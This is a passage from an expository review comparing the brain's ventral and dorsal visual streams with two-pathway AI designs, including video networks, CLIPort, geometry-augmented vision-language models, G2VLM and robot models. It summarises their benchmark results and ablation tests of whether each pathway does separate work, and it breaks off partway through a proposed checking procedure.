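That experiment did not test whether the pathways should exchange signals after they separate, as the brain's streams do. In *ReGraph*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied this exchange in a model that recognises actions, such as pushing something from left to right, in short videos. They chose 33 kinds of action from a larger collection, with 1,000 training videos and 200 test videos of each.

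The dorsal stream receives 12 greyscale frames and divides each into a 14 × 14 grid. The ventral stream receives 3 colour frames and divides each into a 28 × 28 grid. Each stream therefore gets 2,352 image tokens, but the dorsal stream gets more detail in time and the ventral stream more detail in space. The dorsal stream starts from networks already trained to estimate depth, motion and which parts of a picture stand out, and the ventral stream starts from one already trained to represent objects.

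Signals pass from the dorsal stream to the ventral stream through attention. Each ventral token provides a query, and the tokens in the next dorsal layer up provide the keys and values. A learned gate controls how much of the result enters the ventral stream. At the end, each stream makes its own prediction, and the model combines the two with weights that vary from video to video.

The researchers removed or changed parts of the design and trained each version again:

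| Version | Correct on test videos |
|---|---|
| Full model | 74.57% |
| Both streams, no dorsal-to-ventral signals | 72.25% |
| Dorsal stream only | 71.69% |
| Both streams with the same kind of input, no dorsal-to-ventral signals | 69.78% |
| Ventral stream only | 60.38% |

Adding the ventral stream to the dorsal one without any exchange between them raised accuracy by only 0.56 percentage points, or 37 of the 6,600 test videos. With a test set of this size, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.55 points, so this gain could easily be due to chance. Allowing the exchange added another 2.32 points, or 153 videos, so most of the second stream's benefit came from the connection between the streams.

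The versions with and without exchange can be compared fairly directly because they had the same inputs and training settings. The single-stream versions are harder to compare with the full model because they received half as many tokens, had substantially fewer parameters and used different training settings. The full model's lead over them therefore isn't all due to the division. The division also didn't produce the best model in the study. VideoMAE, which has no separate "what" and "where" streams, scored 80.4%, while SlowFast, an older model with two pathways, scored 66.1%.

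Kang and colleagues also tested how the exchange affected the ventral stream, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. The test videos showed objects that had not appeared in the probes' training. In the third ventral layer, the probes identified the action with 59.2% accuracy without the exchange and 95.9% with it. The gate at that layer had also opened, from about 0.28 to 0.47. The ventral stream could apparently get information about the action from the dorsal stream without having to work it out alone.

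Most of the actions depend on motion, so during training the part of the model that combined the two predictions quickly came to rely almost entirely on the dorsal stream, and the ventral stream learned little. To correct this, the researchers had to add a separate training loss for each stream.

Kang and colleagues mainly wanted to know where the brain first forms grid-like codes, regular spatial patterns best known from the entorhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus. In the full model, the proportion of grid-like patterns in the dorsal stream's attention rose from zero in the first layer to 15.3% in the fourth. It did not rise steadily in the version without exchange or in the dorsal stream alone. This is further evidence that connecting the streams changes how they work, even in the dorsal stream, which receives no signals from the ventral stream.

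### What an engineer could copy

Performance tests support sharing the early stages, separating the late ones and letting the pathways exchange signals, but no experiment has tested all three together. Mirebrahimi and colleagues tested early sharing and late separation for categorising and grasping, and Kang and colleagues tested exchange for recognising actions. ReGraph's streams use different networks almost from the start, so its results provide little evidence about whether sharing early layers helps. Signals between its streams also run in only one direction, whereas in the brain they run both ways.

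It is less clear whether a vision-language model (VLM) would benefit from separate pathways. A VLM both names objects and describes their locations in words, so these two tasks may interfere with each other less than categorising and grasping do. Before building a second pathway, engineers could measure whether the gradients for questions about names conflict with those for questions about locations, and in which layers.

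None of these gains shows that faults are easier to find. The researchers measured how fast networks learned, how accurate they became and how closely they matched a brain, but they did not damage one pathway and test whether someone could identify it from the resulting errors. The exchange between streams that made ReGraph more accurate could make the faulty pathway harder to identify. As with the link from L to W in the fault table, an error about movement in the dorsal stream may pass to the ventral stream, and both streams will then predict the wrong action.

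## AI systems built with "what" and "where" pathways

Most of the two-pathway networks discussed so far came from researchers who wanted to explain the brain. Engineers have also divided networks that recognise actions in videos, answer questions about rooms or control robot arms, usually to make them more accurate. Their designs differ in where the pathways part and where they rejoin:

- Separate inputs: one pathway receives ordinary pictures and the other receives something else, such as motion or depth. They may not join until the final prediction.
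- Separate encoders: two vision encoders process the same images, and their outputs join before or inside a language model.
- Separate experts: two stacks of layers run side by side and exchange information through attention at every layer.
- Separate perception and action models: one model interprets the scene and the instruction, and another produces the movement.

### Two-stream video networks

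*Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes an early system with separate inputs. Its spatial stream receives a still frame, and its temporal stream receives optical flow, which records how far each pixel moves horizontally and vertically between frames. Ten steps of flow therefore give 20 numbers per pixel. Each stream scores every candidate action, and the system averages the two sets of scores or passes them to a simple classifier.

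On UCF-101, a collection of about 13,000 videos showing 101 actions, the spatial stream alone was 73.0% accurate, the temporal stream 83.7%, and the two together 88.0%. Keeping the streams separate also allowed the spatial stream to train first on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both streams classified the action, so neither was a "where" pathway.

Simonyan and Zisserman relate their design to the ventral and dorsal streams in one sentence and say they do not investigate the connection further. *Enhancing Video Understanding* (2025), a survey, describes the brain's streams as the inspiration for two-stream networks. Kang and colleagues write that computer vision adopted the two-stream architecture before computational neuroscience did. That may be true of deep networks, but Simonyan and Zisserman cite an earlier hand-designed system with ventral-like and dorsal-like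 streams, and Rueckl and colleagues published their simulations in 1989.

Simonyan and Zisserman also traced errors to the individual streams. Their combined system recognised hammering less reliably than any other action. The spatial stream confused it with head massage, possibly because faces are prominent in both, while the temporal stream confused it with brushing teeth, in which a hand also moves up and down. They could trace these errors because each stream produced its own prediction before the system combined them.

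*SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that uses two frame rates instead of optical flow. In a typical version, the Slow pathway receives 4 frames of a 64-frame clip and the Fast pathway receives 32. The Fast pathway has an eighth as many channels as the Slow pathway and does about 20% of the computation. It sends signals to the Slow pathway at four points. The best version was 79.8% accurate on Kinetics-400, a dataset of 400 kinds of action, 2.1 percentage points better than the previous record.

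SlowFast was partly inspired by the retina, where most cells carry fine detail and colour and a minority respond to rapid change. These two cell types do not correspond to the two cortical streams, and Feichtenhofer and colleagues call their own analogy "rough and premature". They also accept that SlowFast could count as a single-stream network with two frame rates, and say they use the word "pathways" to reflect the biological analogy.

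### CLIPort

*CLIPort* (2021) describes a robot system with "what and where pathways". The system receives an overhead view of a table and an instruction such as "pack the scissors", then chooses where to pick something up and where to put it down. The semantic pathway uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and keeps its weights fixed. The spatial pathway comes from an earlier robot system called Transporter and learns from scratch, using colour and depth. Features from the spatial pathway enter the semantic pathway at several layers, and the system then combines the outputs of both.

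In simulated tasks, the spatial pathway alone levelled off at a score of 50 out of 100 and the semantic pathway alone at 76, while the full system exceeded 90. These scores are good evidence that combining the pathways helps, but weaker evidence of what each pathway does. The spatial pathway alone received no instruction specifying which object the user wanted, and the semantic pathway alone received no depth information. The single-pathway systems were also trained separately, so their scores do not show how the full system would fail if one pathway broke.

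One failure on a real robot had no obvious source in either pathway. The training data had only one example of yellow blocks going into a bowl, and the bowl was blue. The robot then had trouble putting yellow blocks into bowls of other colours. A few more varied examples were enough to make the robot follow the instruction, so repairing a pathway would have been the wrong response.

The design is "broadly inspired by (or vaguely analogous to)" the two-stream hypothesis, according to the paper. The works it cites for the hypothesis are about cells in the visual cortex of cats, cells in the thalamus of monkeys, and the separation of form, colour, movement and depth. They do not include Ungerleider and Mishkin's account or Goodale and Milner's.

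### Adding a geometry encoder to a VLM

The case for a second pathway is more specific in vision-language models, because their vision encoders usually learn by matching whole pictures with captions. *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this teaches an encoder the gist of a scene but only roughly where things are.

Some designers add a depth map, which gives the distance to each point in the photograph. SpatialRGPT uses the same encoder for the photograph and the depth map, but different projectors. RoboRefer gives the depth map its own encoder so that the two do not interfere with each other. SpatialBot finds the pixel at the centre of the relevant object, looks up its depth and adds the number to the question as text. An engineer can read and check that number, which makes SpatialBot closer to a modular design than most VLMs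 with two pathways.

For videos and sets of photographs, designers more often add a pretrained geometry encoder. A common choice is VGGT, which works from ordinary pictures. *Spatial-MLLM* (2025) combines VGGT with a standard vision encoder, and VLM-3R uses a similar network called CUT3R. *Spatial-MLLM* argues that recognising things requires high-level meaning, whereas spatial reasoning requires fine structural detail. This reason for using two encoders doesn't depend on the brain having two streams.

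The encoder's weights usually stay frozen while the rest of the system learns to use its output. Systems combine the image and geometric features in several ways. *SpaceMind* (2025) uses information about the camera's viewpoint to control how much geometry enters the image tokens. *Stream3D-VLM* (2026), which processes video as it arrives, uses attention to gather geometric features for the image tokens and then adds them to the original tokens, so the language model receives tokens that contain both.

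Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialStack*, tested which of VGGT's layers are most useful. They fine-tuned the same VLM, Qwen3.5, with geometry features from different layers and gave it two kinds of question. Some concerned local detail, such as which of two points is nearer the camera, and others required it to combine several views of a room. Adding the features to the output of the vision encoder gave these scores, with SpatialStack's own method in the last row:

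| Source of geometry features | Local detail | Whole scene |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.37 | 64.76 |
| VGGT layer 11 | 66.11 | 64.48 |
| VGGT layer 17 | 63.89 | 65.76 |
| VGGT layer 23 | 64.33 | 66.36 |
| All three layers | 64.69 | 65.15 |
| All three layers, SpatialStack's method | 64.44 | 67.52 |

The earlier layer was best for local detail and the last one for whole scenes, so even the geometry encoder alone contains more than one kind of "where" information. SpatialStack adds the features from layers 11, 17 and 23 to the first, second and third layers of the language model, respectively. This produced the best score on whole scenes but not on local detail.

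Adding geometry helped modestly overall. SpatialStack raised the average across four sets of spatial questions from 68.52 to 69.14, but the score on one set, BLINK-Spatial, fell from 56.10 to 52.12. Fine-tuning helped more. On VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of indoor spaces, Qwen3.5 scored 53.6 before fine-tuning, 64.76 after it and 67.52 with SpatialStack, so about four fifths of the total gain came from fine-tuning without a geometry pathway.

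*SpaceMind++* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the brain more openly, calling a standard vision encoder the "ventral stream" and VGGT the "dorsal stream". The system combines them in a map modelled on the brain's representation of places. It uses VGGT's estimates to assign each image token a 3D position, then divides the scene into small cubes and averages the features of the tokens in each cube, leaving out any that differ too much from the rest. Attention then passes information from this map to the image tokens.

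This map helps with the binding problem because it stores a kettle's features in the cube where the kettle stands. But if VGGT misplaces the kettle, the kettle's features may end up in the same cube as a toaster's. An error that began in the "dorsal" stream could then look like a failure to recognise the kettle.

Other systems use more than two pathways. *Beyond Single Expert* (2026) describes a VLM that draws on five existing networks, which specialise in geometry, depth, object motion, change over time and general appearance. The choice of networks depends on which trained ones are available and useful, and it has no obvious counterpart in the two-stream account.

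### G2VLM

In *G2VLM*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built the two pathways into the VLM itself. They name the two-streams hypothesis as their inspiration and call the model's two halves the "what pathway" and the "where pathway". They cite Goodale and Milner's 1992 paper, which argues that the dorsal stream guides action, but G2VLM doesn't control movement, so it follows the older "where" account.

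The model processes a set of photographs and a question as follows:

1. Two vision encoders receive the photographs. One is DINOv2, which learned from images without captions and preserves low-level detail. The other comes from Qwen2-VL-2B, an existing VLM.
2. The DINOv2 features go to the geometric expert, a stack of 28 layers. The other encoder's features go to the semantic expert, which also has 28 layers and starts with Qwen2-VL-2B's weights.
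3. At every layer, tokens from both experts take part in the same self-attention. A word in the question can therefore draw on geometric features throughout the model.
4. Small decoders turn the geometric expert's output into a camera position for each photograph and a point in space for each pixel. The semantic expert produces the answer in words.

Hu and colleagues trained the experts in two stages. In the first, they froze the semantic expert and trained the geometric one from random weights on scenes with known three-dimensional structure. The loss was

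*L*(geometry) = *L*(points) + 0.2 *L*(camera) + *L*(surfaces)

The first term compares predicted points with real ones and divides each error by the point's distance from the camera. An error of 10 centimetres counts as 0.1 for a point 1 metre away and 0.02 for one 5 metres away. Before the comparison, the predicted points are all multiplied by whichever single factor gives the best fit, because it may be impossible to tell from photographs alone whether a room is full-sized or in a doll's house. The second term measures errors in the camera's rotation and position between pairs of photographs, and the third measures errors in the direction that surfaces face. This stage took ten days on 32 and then 64 graphics processors.

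The second stage trained the model on spatial questions for another three days. The semantic expert always learned from a language loss, which penalises wrong words in the answer. Hu and colleagues compared three treatments of the geometric expert:

- Freeze it, so that its reconstructions stay as accurate as before.
- Train it with the language loss, so that it adapts to the questions.
- Train it with both the language loss and the geometry loss.

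Using both losses improved reconstruction and answers, but it requires three-dimensional measurements for the second stage too, which are hard to collect. Hu and colleagues therefore froze the geometric expert in the main model. They used the language loss alone for G2VLM-SR, a version specialised in spatial reasoning.

The next table gives results on four sets of spatial questions, with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for comparison. GPT-4o answered only a sample of the SPAR-Bench questions.

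| Model | SPAR-Bench | MindCube | OST-Bench | OmniSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 24.60 | 37.83 | 22.59 | 43.90 |
| G2VLM (geometric expert frozen) | 41.66 | 38.83 | 24.60 | 44.13 |
| G2VLM-SR | 54.87 | 48.33 | 37.02 | 50.41 |
| GPT-4o | 36.39 | 38.81 | 53.05 | 50.74 |

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B on the spatial questions without a geometric expert, and it scored 48.93 on SPAR-Bench. As with SpatialStack, fine-tuning alone accounts for about four fifths of the gain, here G2VLM-SR's. The other 5.94 points are reasonable evidence that the geometric expert helps, but G2VLM-SR also has a second stack of 28 layers, so some of the improvement may come from the model's larger size.

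The frozen version scored lower overall than the fine-tuned model without a geometric expert. It was about as good at the simplest questions and better at the intermediate ones, but much worse at the hardest (31.49 against 50.42). An engineer who wanted a dependable "where" pathway would probably still prefer the frozen version, because its geometric expert still does what it was trained to do in the first stage. G2VLM-SR is more accurate, but its second stage trains the geometric expert only to improve answers, without requiring it to keep representing geometry.

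G2VLM's reconstructions are good but uneven. On one depth test, its average relative error was 0.297, compared with 0.335 for VGGT, but VGGT was clearly better on a combined measure of camera rotation and position (88.59 against 74.81). Good geometry also did not guarantee correct answers to questions. On SPAR-Bench questions about how the camera had moved between views, G2VLM-SR was right 28.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% for random guessing. Yet the model's geometric expert could estimate camera rotation to within 30 degrees for almost 98% of image pairs in another dataset. Perhaps the second stage damaged this ability in G2VLM-SR, or perhaps the semantic expert did not use it.

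Hu and colleagues also tested whether the experts need separate encoders. They compared a version that used CLIP for both experts with one that used DINO for geometry and CLIP for meaning. The version with two encoders did better on both reconstruction and spatial questions. This supports using two kinds of visual feature, but the comparison changed the type of encoder as well as the number, so it does not isolate the benefit of separation. Testing a version with DINO for both experts would have helped to distinguish the two effects.

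### Robot models with a separate action module

Robot systems increasingly use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. The survey *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes single-system models from dual-system ones, in which a vision-language model (VLM) interprets the scene and an "action expert" decides how to move. *VLAMotor* (2026) describes a related arrangement in the model π0.5, where a planning component breaks a task into basic actions and a policy module converts them into motor commands.

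This division is closer to Goodale and Milner's distinction between perception and action than to "what" and "where". But the dorsal stream receives its own visual input, which is why D.F. could grasp blocks whose width she could not report. An action module that gets visual information only through the VLM cannot make up for the VLM's mistakes in this way, so if the VLM misjudges an object's width, the description will be wrong and the grasp will be clumsy.

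*DAM-VLA* (2026) describes a robot model that is closer to the brain in this respect. A language model combines the instruction with features from two vision encoders and produces a token that selects between two action models, one for the arm and one for the gripper. Both action models also receive the camera image directly. The split between arm and gripper resembles the separate parietal areas for reaching and grasping, though it is also an obvious way to divide a robot's work.

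Some vision-language-action models pair a slow planner with a fast controller, a design that may draw more on the psychology of reasoning than on studies of the visual cortex. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) cites work on dual processes in human reasoning alongside several "fast-slow" robot models.

Canh, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Human-to-Robot Interaction*, separate the parts more sharply in a robot that learns from videos of people. A "what" stage identifies the action and the object and writes a short command, such as "Picking the blue block up". A "how" stage, which learns by trial and error, carries it out. Only the command passes between the stages, so the researchers could score each one separately. The first classified 89.97% of actions correctly, and the second succeeded in 87.5% of attempts on average. Canh and colleagues compare the process to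 people learning by watching and imitating, and mention the ventral and dorsal streams only when they discuss other systems.

NEO-VLA, a November 2026 robot model from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime Research and the company Ropedia, moves away from separate visual pathways. One of its tasks is to place a tennis ball on top of a can. According to 机器之心's *MMLab@NTU提出原生具身模型NEO-VLA* (2026), the robot must recognise the objects, judge whether the ball is lined up with the can and decide when to let go. NEO-VLA has a separate action module but no separate vision encoder. A single network processes the image and the instruction together at every layer, and the action module can read from any layer.

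According to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), interventions on this network affected the robot's movements most at layers 0 to 10. Geometry, appearance and language had their strongest effects at different depths. The network thus developed some specialisation without separate pathways, as did the undivided network in *From Tasks to Topology*.

NEO-VLA, with its main network frozen, succeeded in 90.9% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. A version built on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with a separate vision encoder, succeeded in 79.5%. When the Qwen3-VL version's action module was also given access to the encoder's intermediate features, the rate fell to 64.9%, so adding connections between parts does not always help. The developers attribute NEO-VLA's advantage to training vision and language together from the start.

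Engineers are also trying to make robots easier to inspect in ways unrelated to visual streams. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports that NVIDIA is introducing tools that let AI agents write interpretable code for robots. An engineer could look for mistakes in such code regardless of how the robot's vision system was organized.

### How closely the designs follow the brain

Vision-language models (VLMs) with two encoders nearly reverse the brain's layout. The brain's streams share their early stages and then separate, while the models' pathways are separate from the first layer and then merge to produce a single answer. Mirebrahimi and colleagues' experiment supported the brain's order, so the experiment only weakly supports adding a second encoder. The usual VLM design makes more sense as a way to reuse networks that other people trained for different purposes.

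The designs resemble the brain more closely in how much their pathways communicate. G2VLM's experts exchange information at all 28 layers, SlowFast's pathways at four points, and CLIPort's at several. When a geometry encoder's output enters a VLM before or near the start of the language model, almost every later layer processes it mixed with the VLM's own features. Most systems modeled on the two streams therefore have a lot of cross-talk and are not modular.

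Researchers have occasionally compared such models directly with the brain. *Brain-Aligned Multi-Stream Video Transformers with Sparse Self-Selection* (2026) compares a video model's "what" and "where" streams with electrical recordings from people's scalps. The later "what" layers best matched signals from electrodes over ventral occipital and inferior temporal areas, and the later "where" layers best matched those over parietal and lateral occipital areas. These results fit the two-stream account, but scalp electrodes pick up activity from a wide area, so they cannot show precisely which parts of the brain the streams resemble.

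The main argument for these systems is accuracy. Their designers report higher scores on videos, spatial questions or robot tasks, and compare versions with and without a pathway to show that it improves the score. These comparisons do not test whether the pathway makes faults easier to find. Simonyan and Zisserman's analysis of hammering comes closest to such a test, and it depended on each stream giving a separate answer. G2VLM and the VLMs with geometry encoders combine their pathways before giving a single answer.

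## Whether a separate pathway does separate work

G2VLM and the VLMs with geometry encoders are designed with two visual pathways, but the argument's third premise requires those pathways to do different work. Researchers have tested this by training the same model with and without a geometry pathway, and by interfering with a model after training. Some geometry pathways contributed almost nothing. In other models, researchers found specialised processing that had no pathway built for it.

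### Geometry pathways that add little

In *Render to Reason*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small VLMs on questions about indoor scenes, with and without features from the geometry encoder VGGT. They used two existing tests, VSI-Bench and ReVSI, and one of their own, 3D-Point-QA. The existing tests refer to objects by name, so a model can fail a question about a sofa because it cannot find the sofa. 3D-Point-QA marks points with coloured arrows, and its questions, such as how far apart two points are, require geometry but very little recognition.

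| Points gained by adding geometry features | VSI-Bench | ReVSI | 3D-Point-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

The separate pathway helped most on the test that isolates geometry. But it made little difference on questions about whole scenes, which are the usual reason for adding it.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning*, found much the same with a larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Adding geometry in the ordinary way raised its VSI-Bench score from 49.8 to 50.2 but lowered its score on a test about moving objects from 64.0 to 62.8. The second test has 1,484 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The drop may therefore be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

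### Why training can bypass a pathway

Wu and colleagues blame the training signal. A VLM can answer many spatial questions from appearance and general knowledge. For example, it can estimate a refrigerator's height without measuring anything, because most refrigerators are about the same height.

If appearance alone already gives the correct answer a high probability, training hardly changes the geometry pathway, even if that pathway could have produced the answer more reliably. When the model gives the correct answer probability *p*, the usual loss is −log *p*, and its gradient with respect to that answer's score is *p* − 1. Every change to the geometry pathway depends on this gradient, passed back through the network. A model that guesses among four options has *p* = 0.25, so the gradient has size 0.75. If appearance alone gives *p* = 0.95, the size is 0.05, fifteen times smaller.

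This explanation is an inference from test scores, but two failed remedies support it. Wu and colleagues first suspected that the language model could not interpret the geometry features, so they trained the connection between the two on geometry alone. The model got better at answering from geometry by itself but not at answering from both sources. They then trained the model to predict VGGT's own features for an unseen viewpoint, and its VSI-Bench score fell by 1.5 points. The geometry pathway could do that task without appearance information, so the model did not have to learn to combine the two sources.

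Ordinary training does not always fail, however. In *GeoReader*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MindCube, a set of questions about how several views of a scene fit together. Without geometry, the VLM answered 68.6% of 1,050 test questions correctly. With VGGT features added through attention and only the answers as a training signal, it answered 86.1% correctly. This result is compatible with the earlier failure if MindCube questions are hard to answer from appearance, since the geometry pathway would then receive strong gradients. Whether a model uses a pathway therefore depends partly on the training questions and cannot be determined from the architecture alone.

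### A task that needs both pathways

Wu and colleagues remedied the problem with an extra training task. The model receives five frames from a video and the camera position of a sixth, unseen frame. It has to predict what would be visible from that position by labelling each cell of a 16 × 16 grid with a category such as floor, wall, table or seating. The task requires both geometry, to work out which surfaces are visible, and appearance, to identify them.

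To check that the task needed both geometry and appearance, the researchers trained a variant that let them remove either one. Without geometry, its predictions resembled the last frame it had received instead of the new view, and without appearance, it could not label the surfaces sensibly.

With this extra task, geometry features raised InternVL3.5-4B's score by 3.0 points on VSI-Bench instead of 0.1, and by 2.1 on ReVSI instead of 0.9. But on 3D-Point-QA, a test designed to isolate geometry, the model scored 60.6 without geometry features and 59.9 with them after the extra task. The language model had apparently learned to extract much of the same information from the appearance features, which made the two encoders largely redundant on this test.

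GeoSR, the system in *Make Geometry Matter*, instead hides 80% of the appearance tokens about half the time during training, so that the model has to use geometry to fill the gaps. A learned gate also sets the proportion of geometry and appearance in each token. These changes raised the VSI-Bench score to 51.9 and the score on moving objects to 66.1.

When Wu and colleagues retrained GeoSR's method in their own Qwen model, the model's 3D-Point-QA score rose from 77.1 to 84.8, but its VSI-Bench score barely changed, from 67.0 to 67.2, and its ReVSI score fell from 51.5 to 50.7. The model became much better at extracting geometry but no better at answering questions about whole scenes. Getting a model to use a pathway is evidently not enough to improve its performance on the task the engineer cares about.

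### Removing the geometry and swapping it

Comparing separately trained models shows what a pathway adds, but not whether a particular model relies on it. To test this, Li and colleagues interfered with their finished model.

GeoReader trains in two stages. In the first, small networks called Readers learn to turn each view's camera position or depth map into a single token. Their training signal comes from a frozen VLM, which has to describe the geometry in words, such as how many metres the camera moved to the right. The second stage freezes the Readers and fine-tunes the VLM to answer questions using their tokens.

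For the interventions, Li and colleagues supplied camera positions taken from the dataset's annotations, which excludes estimation errors. They compared GeoReader with 3DThinker, a VLM that generates internal tokens trained to match VGGT's features:

| Geometry | GeoReader | 3DThinker (first training stage) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.2% | 62.7% |
| Removed | 77.2% | 62.9% |
| Swapped | 63.1% | 61.5% |

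For GeoReader, swapping meant shuffling the camera positions among the views in one question. For 3DThinker, it meant using the tokens from a different question with a different correct answer.

Removing 3DThinker's geometry tokens cannot by itself show that the model doesn't use them, because it might be able to get the same information from the images. Swapping the tokens helps to distinguish redundancy from disuse, because a model that used both sources would get conflicting information and should make more mistakes. After the swap, 3DThinker answered only 12 fewer of 1,050 questions correctly. This is good evidence that its answers hardly depend on the geometry tokens, even though training had made those tokens resemble real geometry features. The result applies only to the version released after the first training stage. The developers have not released the finished version, which scores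 75.2%.

GeoReader uses its geometry. Shuffling the camera positions lowered its score more than removing them did, to below the 68.6% that the same VLM reached when trained without geometry.

The size of the pathway's contribution is harder to determine. Removing it lowered the score by 12.0 points, but GeoReader outscores the version trained without geometry by 20.6 points. In *Render to Reason*, the discrepancy is reversed. Geometry features added only 0.8 points to Qwen3-VL-4B's ReVSI score, yet switching them off after training lowered it by 5.2. The model had come to depend on features that barely improved its score. After the extra training task, the loss from switching geometry off grew to 8.9 points. Wu and colleagues compare these losses only with each other, since neither model had learned to work without geometry. Farah's objection to the locality assumption applies here too.

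Li and colleagues also checked whether geometry helps with some kinds of question more than others. They sorted 59 kinds of question from six tests by whether an answer requires measurement, such as a size, a distance or a camera movement. Geometry estimated from the images raised accuracy from 56.7% to 59.6% on the measurement questions and from 67.3% to 67.5% on the rest. This is a modest sign of specialisation, though it was found by comparing two trained models rather than by disabling the pathway in one.

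Two of GeoReader's mistakes suggest how such a pathway could help engineers diagnose failures. In one, the second and third views were turned 90° and 180° from the first, but the estimated turns were 50° and 124°, and the model named objects from the wrong view. In the other, the estimated turn was roughly correct, but the model gave the answer that would have been right from a different viewpoint. An engineer could reasonably suspect the camera estimate in the first case and the VLM in the second, because the camera positions exist as ordinary numbers before the Readers convert them into tokens.

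### Specialisation without a built-in pathway

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for specialised processing inside the language model. They gave text-only questions to ten versions of multimodal models. Some questions invited a mental picture, such as whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start. Others required only manipulating symbols, such as whether "not (True and False)" is true.

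The researchers averaged a model's internal vectors for text and for images, then took the direction from one average to the other:

*v* = (*μ*(text) − *μ*(image)) / ‖*μ*(text) − *μ*(image)‖

While the model answered a question, they removed some or all of each vector's component along *v*:

*h* ← *h* − *α*(*h* · *v*)*v*

Setting *α* = 1 removes all of *h*'s component along *v* and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. For example, if *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (5, 0), then *h* · *v* = 3, and the new vector is (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4).

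Removing the direction at one layer of Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy on the navigation questions by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on the logic questions by 5.6. Nine of the ten versions showed a selective effect, though the researchers used a different pair of tasks for the four Qwen3-VL models. The exception was Chameleon-30B. Seven earlier attempts to find or remove a relevant direction in it had failed, but the effect appeared once the researchers computed the direction from images processed through the model's own image-processing route. A null result from an ablation may therefore mean only that the researcher removed the wrong thing.

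Some of this specialisation does not require training on images. A direction taken from Qwen2.5-VL produced an 18.5-point gap in Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model from the same family. But Chameleon's direction had almost no effect on the text-only LLaMA-7B, which suggests training on images introduced the specialisation in Chameleon.

### Is it really a double dissociation?

The result that Zhang, Wang and colleagues call a double dissociation is a single dissociation in the neurological sense, because no second ablation produces the reverse pattern. The navigation questions might just be easier to disrupt.

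The researchers' best answer to this objection is a comparison with random directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/4,096, or about 0.024%, of a vector's squared length. The text–image direction carried about five times as much at the layer where removing it did the most harm, so removing it disturbs the vectors more. The researchers therefore scaled up 20 random removals until they changed the vectors by the same amount. These produced an average gap of −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6, while removing the text–image direction produced a gap of 15.2 points. The size of the disturbance alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the effect.

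The headline result still has a problem, because Chameleon-7B answered only 42.0% of the yes-or-no navigation questions correctly before the intervention, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers accept that some of the changes in such scores reflect a change in the form of the answers rather than in the reasoning.

A better example is Qwen3-VL-8B's performance on questions about how a scene would look from another position. Its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although it still answered almost all the questions completely. Random directions changed accuracy on such questions by no more than 4 points.

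The same ablation also impaired nonspatial tasks, so "where" pathway would be an inaccurate label for the ablated direction. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at tracking each object's colour after 12 repaintings fell from 96.0% to 44.0%. In the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, accuracy at recalling the colours and materials of objects fell from 100% to 29%.

### Two copies in Emu3, two routes in Janus-Pro

In one model, Emu3, the effect appeared in two blocks of layers, one at the start and one at the end. Removing the direction from either block impaired much the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of losses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took this as a sign of redundant copies.

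That reading is doubtful because if one block were a backup for the other, the model should have coped with losing either, but each removal caused harm. Two successive stages of one process would fit this better. The early removal also affected more than navigation. Navigation accuracy fell from 41.6% to zero, and since the reported gap was 20.8 points, accuracy on the logic questions must have fallen by about 21 points too.

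The researchers first computed Emu3's direction from random image tokens. When they used real photographs instead, the early effect remained but the late one disappeared (a gap of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −9.2 to 8.8). They now attribute the second copy to the artificial inputs.

Janus-Pro offers a chance to test for a true double dissociation, because it has separate routes for interpreting images and generating them, both connected to the same language model. The researchers computed one direction for each route and removed each in turn, using 150 questions of each of 27 kinds. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, included:

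| Task | Generation direction removed | Interpretation direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Putting five objects in order | −24.0 | +1.3 |
| Reasoning about a sequence of events | −1.3 | −13.3 |
| Navigation | −28.7 | −24.0 |

The crossed pattern in the first two rows does not hold up well. Removing the generation direction lowered the score by only 0.7 points with three objects to order and 3.3 with seven, which makes little sense if that direction carries the ability to order things. A few striking contrasts among 27 tasks are also likely to occur by chance. Both removals also lowered performance on the most obviously spatial task.

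The contrast was clearer in BAGEL, another model with two such routes. Removing its generation direction hurt spatial tasks 16.8 points more than symbolic ones, while removing its interpretation direction had no such selective effect. But the generation direction was not purely spatial, because removing it also lowered scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 53.6 points.

BAGEL also shows why a probe is not enough to establish that a pathway does separate work. A probe using only the interpretation direction could distinguish navigation questions from logic questions with up to 74% accuracy, but removing that direction did not selectively impair navigation.

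### Checking a claimed pathway

These studies suggest a procedure for an engineer who wants to know whether a "where" pathway deserves its name:

1. Train the same model on the same questions without the pathway. The difference in accuracy shows what the pathway adds, provided that the two models are of similar size.
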